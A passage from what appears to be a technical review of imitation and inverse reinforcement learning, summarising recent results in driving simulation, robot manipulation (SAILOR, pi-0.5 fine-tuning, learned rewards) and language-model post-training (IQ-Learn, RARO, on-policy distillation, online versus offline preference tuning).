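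Igl and colleagues then added a search that runs 16 versions of each simulation in parallel. Every two seconds, it discards the half that a discriminator rates least realistic and copies the rest. On its own, the search made traffic less varied, and right turns became too rare. Giving each vehicle a route at the start largely fixed this. With both additions, the collision rate fell to 1.8% for the BC version and 2.4% for the MGAIL version.

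The BC version did slightly better on most measures, but it is no longer offline imitation, because it also trains on rollouts that the search kept. The discriminator learns from such rollouts too. The result suggests that a learner can get much of the benefit of interaction by using a learned score to choose among rollouts, even if it trains its policy by cloning. A car on the road can't use this search directly, because it can't undo the last two seconds and try again.

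### Searching before acting

A robot with a model of its environment can try out several futures before it moves. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, combined this kind of search with IRL for tasks such as opening a door or putting a can in the correct bin. Their system, SAILOR, has four learned parts:

- A cloned diffusion policy looks at the camera images and proposes the next eight actions.
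- A *world model* predicts what will follow from any sequence of actions.
- A reward model, trained as in IRL to separate the expert's states from the learner's, scores the predictions.
- A critic estimates the reward to be expected after the eight steps.

At each step, SAILOR generates 256 random corrections to the proposed plan, runs them through the world model and keeps the ones with the highest scores. It then generates new corrections similar to those and repeats, for six rounds in total. The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan before the search starts again. If the gripper has just missed a handle, the cloned policy may have no example of what to do next, but the search can still find actions that lead back to states like the expert's.

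Training begins with rollouts of the cloned policy, which use about a fifth of the interaction budget. SAILOR then alternates between running the full system and updating the world model, reward and critic on a mixture of its own data and the expert's. It also periodically trains the cloned policy to copy the corrected actions. This step resembles DAgger, with the search in place of the human expert.

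Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks with 1 to 100 demonstrations and 100,000 to 500,000 environment steps, depending on the task. SAILOR beat a diffusion policy cloned from the same demonstrations on every task and at every dataset size. They also collected up to 200 demonstrations for some tasks, but the cloned policy stopped improving after about 100 and never matched SAILOR, even with five to ten times as many demonstrations.

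SAILOR needed far more practice than the number of demonstrations suggests. In one task, placing a round tool in a slot, an episode lasts at most 300 steps, so 500,000 steps of interaction allow at least 1,667 attempts. A run of that length took 36 hours on one GPU. An IRL method without a world model did worse even with five times as much interaction. The world model lets SAILOR compare many possible actions from each state it visits, while the other method learns only from the actions it took.

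### Improving large cloned policies

Recent robot systems often start from a large model trained by behavioral cloning (BC) on recordings of many tasks. These models can still fail because of a mistake made much earlier in a task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence describes a robot that could not insert a portafilter, the handled coffee holder, into an espresso machine because the robot had picked it up at the wrong angle. A BC loss would penalize that grasp only slightly. The company's method learns a value function from the robot's experience, so a drop in predicted value can help identify the bad grasp.

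*π∗0.6* (2025) reports that this method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and cut failures by half or more. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. This is strong evidence that practice on real hardware can improve a cloned policy, but weaker evidence for IRL, because the training data also included human corrections, which standard IRL doesn't use.

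Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*. They trained pi-0.5, a large model from Physical Intelligence, further on demonstrations of their own tasks, then froze it and trained a much smaller policy alongside it. The robot carried out the average of the two policies' actions. The reward came from CSIL, which rewards actions that are likely under a cloned policy and gives zero reward in unfamiliar states.

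This choice of reward was meant to keep the cloned policy from getting worse early in training. In six simulated tasks, the method was the only one tested that never performed worse than the original model. It raised success at threading, a task that requires precise insertion, from 14% to 92%, and reached at least 90% on five of the six tasks. The strongest competitor, which was rewarded only for completing the task, matched it on three tasks and beat it on one.

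Scherer and colleagues also asked whether collecting more demonstrations would have worked as well. They trained pi-0.5 on 2,000 demonstrations per task instead of 200, for five of the tasks. Their measure of cumulative failure implies the following success rates. The last column is an average over the whole training run, including the early part, so it understates the final policy:

| Task | Cloned, 200 demonstrations | Cloned, 2,000 demonstrations | IRL, average during training |
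|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| Mug cleanup | 68% | 76% | 79% |
| Threading | 14% | 2% | 79% |
| Nut assembly | 22% | 54% | 28% |
| Hammer cleanup | 98% | 100% | 99% |

More demonstrations helped on every task except threading, but they clearly beat IRL only on nut assembly, a long task on which IRL made little progress. IRL used no more than about 2,000 episodes on most of the tasks, so it wasn't simply getting more data. However, the extra demonstrations came from the same software that had generated the original 200 from ten source recordings, so 2,000 demonstrations by people might have been more varied and more useful.

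The comparison on a real robot avoids this problem. The robot had to push a cube along a track with a rounded tool that the cube easily slipped off. After 50,000 steps of practice, or about 28 minutes, the IRL policy succeeded almost every time. When Scherer and colleagues instead gave pi-0.5 an additional 50,000 steps of human demonstrations, it succeeded about half the time. Robot practice was therefore more useful than the same amount of expert demonstration, at least on this task, where failure did no damage. Each success rate comes from only 25 attempts, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

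The method depends on a reasonably good cloned policy, because it derives the reward from that policy. It also reinforces the expert's bad habits, such as hesitating before a movement.

Other studies report similar gains from practice with different kinds of feedback. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy trained on 40 to 200 demonstrations per task succeeded in 43.4% of attempts on a real robot. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised this to 75.1%. The gain ranged from 5 percentage points on a task the policy had nearly mastered to 50 points on a task with a cup. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) recommends practice for the parts of a task that are hard to learn from demonstrations alone. Its example is a screwdriver, which is easy to pick up but hard to align with a tiny screw.

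### Mistakes in the learned reward

A robot that practices on its own needs a way to judge whether it has succeeded. Many researchers now use a large vision-language model for this, so they don't have to train a new reward for each task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot. When an unmodified model judged its attempts, the robot often received credit for failures and learned a much weaker policy than it did after the researchers used demonstrations to tune the model's prompt. With the tuned prompt, the robot did about as well as with a hand-written test for success.

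Learned rewards can also fail when the scene looks different. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) changed the objects, their positions and the camera angle in simulated tasks. Existing reward models failed badly, while the paper's own model, also learned from a few demonstrations, still led to high success rates.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models ranked complete attempts well enough to pick out the successful ones. Their step-by-step scores were less reliable because they tended to follow how far along the attempt was rather than whether the task was getting done. None of the models indicated when the camera missed the decisive moment.

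This matters more for reinforcement learning than for sorting videos, because a policy in training will find and repeat whatever earns a high score. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which training against a fixed learned reward increased both successes and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. The outer loop of IRL offers some protection because it keeps updating the reward on the learner's latest behavior. SAILOR does this, and its performance didn't drop even when its search covered eight times as many candidates as in training.

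### Cloning without interaction

Methods other than interaction can keep a robot's errors from compounding. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that either of two changes to BC can, under different conditions, prevent the error from growing exponentially.

The first is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses a sequence of actions in advance and executes them without observing the new states in between. This works if the system is stable without feedback from the policy, meaning that the effects of a small error die out. Many robot arms meet this condition because a low-level controller moves the hand to the position the policy outputs. If that position is off by a centimeter, the hand ends up about a centimeter off, and the error doesn't grow. A policy that reacts at every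 step can destabilize even such a system by responding to its own errors.

Chunking isn't enough if the system is unstable, because no algorithm that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can then avoid exponential error growth on every problem. The second change is therefore to add small random disturbances to some of the expert's actions during recording, so the data include the expert's corrections. In a simulated running task, BC with enough added noise did about as well as methods that repeatedly query the expert. On Humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse, because its early policies were too poor to produce useful rollouts.

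These results weaken the case for interaction on tasks where the learner mainly needs to correct small deviations. They assume that the expert's control is stable and that the learner can predict the expert's actions accurately, which may not be possible if the learner has a different body or fewer sensors.

The robot experiments also suggest that chunking has limits. In the cube-pushing task, pi-0.5 produced its actions in chunks of ten, each lasting a third of a second, and still failed about half the time after extra demonstrations. A controller that stabilizes the arm can't stop the cube from slipping off the tool. SAILOR's results are weaker evidence about chunking, because the cloned policy it beat predicted eight actions but used only the first before predicting again.

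Adding noise requires control over how the demonstrations are recorded, which Igl and colleagues didn't have because their data came from cars that had already driven on public roads. Disturbing the steering on public roads would also be dangerous, so a developer who wants examples of recovery from larger mistakes still needs a simulator.

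## Language models

A language model can generate rollouts without a simulator, because each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next. Rollouts are therefore easier and safer to collect than in driving or robotics, but it is less obvious what the model can learn from them.

### Text generation as imitation

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that the transitions are deterministic and known, because the next state is the old text with the new token at the end. For example, adding "is" to "The color of the sky" always gives "The color of the sky is". The episode ends when the model picks an end marker or reaches the length limit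 T. As in driving, the reward is hard to write down.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) adapts a pretrained model to a set of example responses. It maximizes the log probability of each token in the examples, given the tokens before it, so it is BC with log loss. A 500-token response provides 500 state-action pairs. After training, the model continues its own text instead of an expert's, which creates the same mismatch as in a driving policy trained with BC.

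A rollout is one of the model's own responses. Generating one takes computing time but no outside environment, unless the model uses tools. If the model runs a web search, the next state includes the search results, which the model can't work out in advance.

Some papers treat the whole response as a single action, so that T = 1. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) does this on the grounds that text generation has no meaningful transition dynamics. Treating each token as an action is also valid, and a method that does so can give the model feedback on which part of a response went wrong.

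### Adding a value term to supervised fine-tuning

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared SFT with GAIL and IQ-Learn on T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. They rewrote IQ-Learn's loss for one example response as

Σₜ [ −log π(aₜ | sₜ) + λ · ( V(sₜ) + log π(aₜ | sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) )² ]

The first term is SFT, and the second penalizes large implied rewards. The network's raw output scores serve as Q, and V is computed from them as in the original IQ-Learn. SFT doesn't constrain V, since adding 5 to every token's score raises V by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The penalty links V at one token to V at the next, so the model's choice of token also depends on the text that follows it in the examples. This version needs no rollouts, and setting the penalty weight λ to zero recovers SFT.

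On grade-school math problems and news summaries, offline IQ-Learn scored slightly higher than SFT and produced more varied responses. With a PaLM 2 model, it also improved on SFT in math, summarization and translation. GAIL was less practical because on T5 it had to start from a model already trained with SFT, and on PaLM 2 it was very hard to stabilize.

Wulfmeier and colleagues then added rollouts to IQ-Learn. On the math problems, the smallest T5 model's accuracy barely changed, though its responses became considerably more varied. The rollouts also made training much slower:

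| Milliseconds per batch | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling, for online methods | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

With sampling included, an IQ-Learn step took about three to five times as long as an SFT step. Without sampling, it took at most 1.4 times as long. The ratios are approximate because the SFT batches were smaller.

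Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved so little because the model can't take back a token. A car that drifts can steer back into its lane, but a model that writes a wrong token can never return exactly to the expert's path. They mention an earlier method, SequenceMatch, that gives the model a special token for changing its previous choice.

Rollouts were more useful for learning a reward. With some online data, the total implied reward of a response had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality and 0.43 with one of translation quality. For SFT, the same correlations were close to zero. On the math problems, the correlation with accuracy was only 0.17, perhaps because accuracy depends only on the final number, while the reward is summed over the whole response.

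### Learning to reason from finished answers

Demonstrations often contain an answer but not the reasoning behind it. Many current models write out their reasoning, a *chain of thought* z, before giving an answer a to a question q. The probability of the expert's answer is then a sum over every chain of thought that could precede it:

π(a | q) = Σ_z π(z | q) · π(a | q, z)

There are far too many chains to add up, so plain maximum likelihood is impractical here. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use IRL instead, with a reward that depends only on the question and the final answer. They prove that if the policy is optimal for the current reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the gradient of the likelihood is proportional to

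average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the policy's answers

This is the update rule of maximum entropy IRL. The rollouts supply the missing reasoning, which can take any form as long as the model's answers resemble the expert's.

Their method, RARO, uses a single language model as both the policy and the *critic*, which here means a discriminator rather than an estimate of Q. On the math tasks, each cycle works as follows:

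1. The policy writes 16 chains of thought and answers for each question.
2. The critic compares each answer with the expert's. After some reasoning of its own, it either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly and 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model on both tasks.

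If the two answers are identical, the critic would be right only half the time by picking one, so its expected reward is higher if it declares a tie. The policy therefore gets a reward of 0.6 for matching the expert. If the answers differ, the critic should pick one only when its chance of being right is above 55%. Half of the critic's comparisons use answers from earlier rounds, because otherwise the policy can mislead the critic by cycling through strategies it used before.

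Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains about 103,000 math problems, and the poetry task asks for a poem that fits a short description. The table compares RARO with SFT and two other forms of reinforcement learning. One rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable under the model itself, and the other uses a program that checks whether the answer is correct:

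| Task and model size | SFT | Own-probability reward | RARO | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 2.2% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9% | 3.9% | 25.0% | none |

The poetry figures show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original, so they depend on another model's taste.

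RARO's advantage over SFT comes partly from writing longer responses. On Countdown, SFT's accuracy stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit. RARO scored only 33.1% with 256 tokens, matched SFT with 512, and reached 61.3% with 4,096. But reasoning before answering is not enough by itself. When Cai and colleagues had the original model write explanations for the expert's answers and then ran SFT on both, Countdown accuracy fell to 12.5%.

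RARO also taught the model to correct itself. In one example, it tries 19 wrong expressions before finding that 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24. Only the final answer counts, so failed attempts in the chain of thought only use extra tokens, and the model can recover from them, unlike in translation, where every word is part of the result. The expert's answers don't show this kind of search, so the model has to discover it in its own rollouts.

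RARO requires much more computation than SFT. The SFT runs used eight H100 GPUs, while RARO used 16 for the two smaller models and 32 for the largest. Each RARO step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath than a step of training with an answer checker. RARO also needed more steps because the critic had to learn too.

The gains also depend on keeping the game stable. When the critic was trained without old answers, the 1.5B model's DeepMath accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. Rewards on the poetry task oscillated even in the full version. Cai and colleagues chose models that had not learned to reason, so it is unclear how much RARO would add to a model that already reasons well.

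*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar loop in which one model both generates and judges text. It lists difficulties such as getting varied samples and keeping updates stable when the text consists of discrete tokens.

### On-policy distillation

*Distillation* trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In offline distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student clones them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. Viano and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues (2024) as an example of on-policy distillation, and list Lu and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) among recent studies of distillation.

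A common objective is the average, over the student's own responses, of

Σₜ [ log π_student(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_teacher(aₜ | sₜ) ]

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the token subtracts 0.2. The student therefore learns where its response went wrong, whereas RARO's critic gives one score for the whole answer.

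On-policy distillation is on-policy imitation with an expert that can be queried, so it resembles DAgger more than IRL. Because the teacher is a program, it doesn't get tired or answer late. It also gives a probability for every possible token, not just the one it would choose. The method only works with a teacher that can be queried this way, so it can't learn from a collection of human-written essays or from a commercial model whose provider doesn't reveal its probabilities.

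In reinforcement learning terms, the distillation objective is equivalent to maximizing the student's entropy plus a reward of log π_teacher. That reward never changes, so training needs no outer loop to update it. CSIL and CoPT-AIL similarly build their rewards from a cloned policy, but a distillation teacher can score unfamiliar text directly.

*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* showed in tests that on-policy distillation has no clear advantage if the student can reproduce the teacher. In practice the student usually can't, and Viano and colleagues leave open whether value-based methods like OVI would help such a student.

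Many distillation methods train on a mixture of teacher and student responses. Viano and colleagues prove that a version of OVI can benefit from such a mixture. This version succeeds if the learner can represent either the expert's Q-function or the Q-functions of all the policies it tries, and the designer doesn't need to know which condition holds.

Whether on-policy distillation takes more compute than offline distillation depends on how often the student can reuse the teacher's text. Suppose that processing a token takes 1 unit of compute for the student and 10 for the teacher, that generating a token takes five times as much as processing one, and that a student update takes 3 units per token. Offline distillation then takes 50 units per token for the teacher to generate a response, plus 3 each time the student trains on it. On-policy distillation takes 18 units per token for every update: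 5 for the student to generate the response, 10 for the teacher to process it, and 3 for the update.

| Updates per response | Offline | On-policy, with new text each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 18 |
| 3 | 59 | 54 |
| 4 | 62 | 72 |

At these invented prices, on-policy distillation is cheaper until the offline student reuses each response about four times. On-policy distillation would also be the better choice if it needed fewer updates to reach the same quality.

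### Why the model's own samples can help

Text generation has deterministic transitions, so by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem, maximum entropy IRL is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the same policies. It is therefore puzzling that methods using rollouts often do better.

*Self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN) shows how rollouts can fail to help. In each round, the previous version of the model writes a response to every prompt, and training makes the expert's response more likely relative to the generated one. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* analyzes SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that a simplified version has the same average gradient as SFT. Apart from a constant, the generated responses y contribute

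Σ_y π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. The samples add noise to the gradient but don't change its average direction. This exact cancellation requires a linear loss and samples from the current model, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from other versions of SPIN.

Swamy and colleagues studied the puzzle in *preference tuning*, where the data show which of two responses people prefer. Offline preference tuning trains the policy directly on these comparisons. Online preference tuning first trains a reward model on them, then uses it to score the policy's new responses. They prove that the two approaches give the same policy if both optimize perfectly and the reward model can represent all the rewards that correspond to policies in the policy class, and no others.

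They then compared online and offline training in practice, using Pythia language models to summarize online posts. Both methods started from the same model and used the same preference data and training algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO). In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new training pair. Online training scored about 10 to 12 percentage points higher when GPT-4o judged the summaries, regardless of how much of the preference data they used.

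Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for this gap:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the starting model | Use the same regularizer in both | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Use preference data from a single model's summaries | Online training still improved the offline policy |
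| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | Compare them on familiar text too | They were also better there, for unknown reasons |

These tests don't show that the factors never matter, only that they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, it is easy to check whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding such a route requires choosing the right turn at every junction. If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, they can learn to judge responses accurately from less data than they would need to learn to write good ones. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well under a simple judge.

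This is close to the usual argument for IRL, that a structured reward class rules out policies BC would have to search over. But here the reward model is as large as the policy and can represent equally complicated functions. The benefit therefore depends on training favoring simple functions, which is plausible for neural networks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A reward model scores a complete response, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. The policy's token scores act as Q-values, so they have to reflect everything that might follow. Swamy and colleagues conclude that learning Q directly is as hard as learning the policy. If so, offline IQ-Learn doesn't benefit from a reward model that is easier to learn than the policy, and its gains over SFT probably come from its penalty term.

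Three results support their explanation:

- Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries as reward models of the same size.
- When the task was to write a summary of just two words, online training improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. Writing two words is hardly more difficult than judging them.
- When the score measured overlap with a particular human summary, online training gave no improvement. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it.

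The second test's result may also be because 25 two-word summaries differ too little for ranking them to be useful. All three tests concern summarization from preference data, so they are only indirect evidence for the same explanation of imitation.

RARO's results suggest another reason. Its demonstrations leave out the reasoning, so calculating the likelihood takes too much compute, and the equivalence with maximum likelihood doesn't provide a practical alternative to rollouts. The reward based on the model's own probabilities also used rollouts but did much worse, so the learned critic must have helped too.

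Swamy and colleagues predict that online training will help more on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations or tool use. With tools, the original reason for interaction also applies again, because the model has to find out what its actions lead to.

### Searching one token at a time

Viano and colleagues give a computational reason for interaction during training. They consider a model that writes a chain of thought and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct. An earlier method by Joshi and colleagues uses the expert's demonstrations to learn a reward for complete responses, then searches for the response with the highest reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses.

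OVI learns the expert's Q-function, which summarizes how the rest of the response is likely to turn out. It can therefore choose one token at a time without searching through every continuation. With 50,000 possible tokens at each of 100 steps, it makes five million comparisons. Viano and colleagues describe this as an exponential computational improvement.

The learner needs an expert it can query and a network that can represent the expert's Q-function at every step. Judging a partial solution can be harder than checking a final answer, but developers already train *process reward models* to score intermediate steps. Viano and colleagues see their result as a theoretical justification for combining such models with on-policy training.

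The result is entirely theoretical, and the guarantee is far from practical. For 100-token responses and an acceptable loss of 0.1, OVI's bound implies about 10¹⁵ expert queries, ignoring constants and the size of the Q-function class. A variant called OVI+ reduces this to about 10⁸ by reusing the expert's answers, but the bound on the learner's rollouts stays near 10¹⁵.
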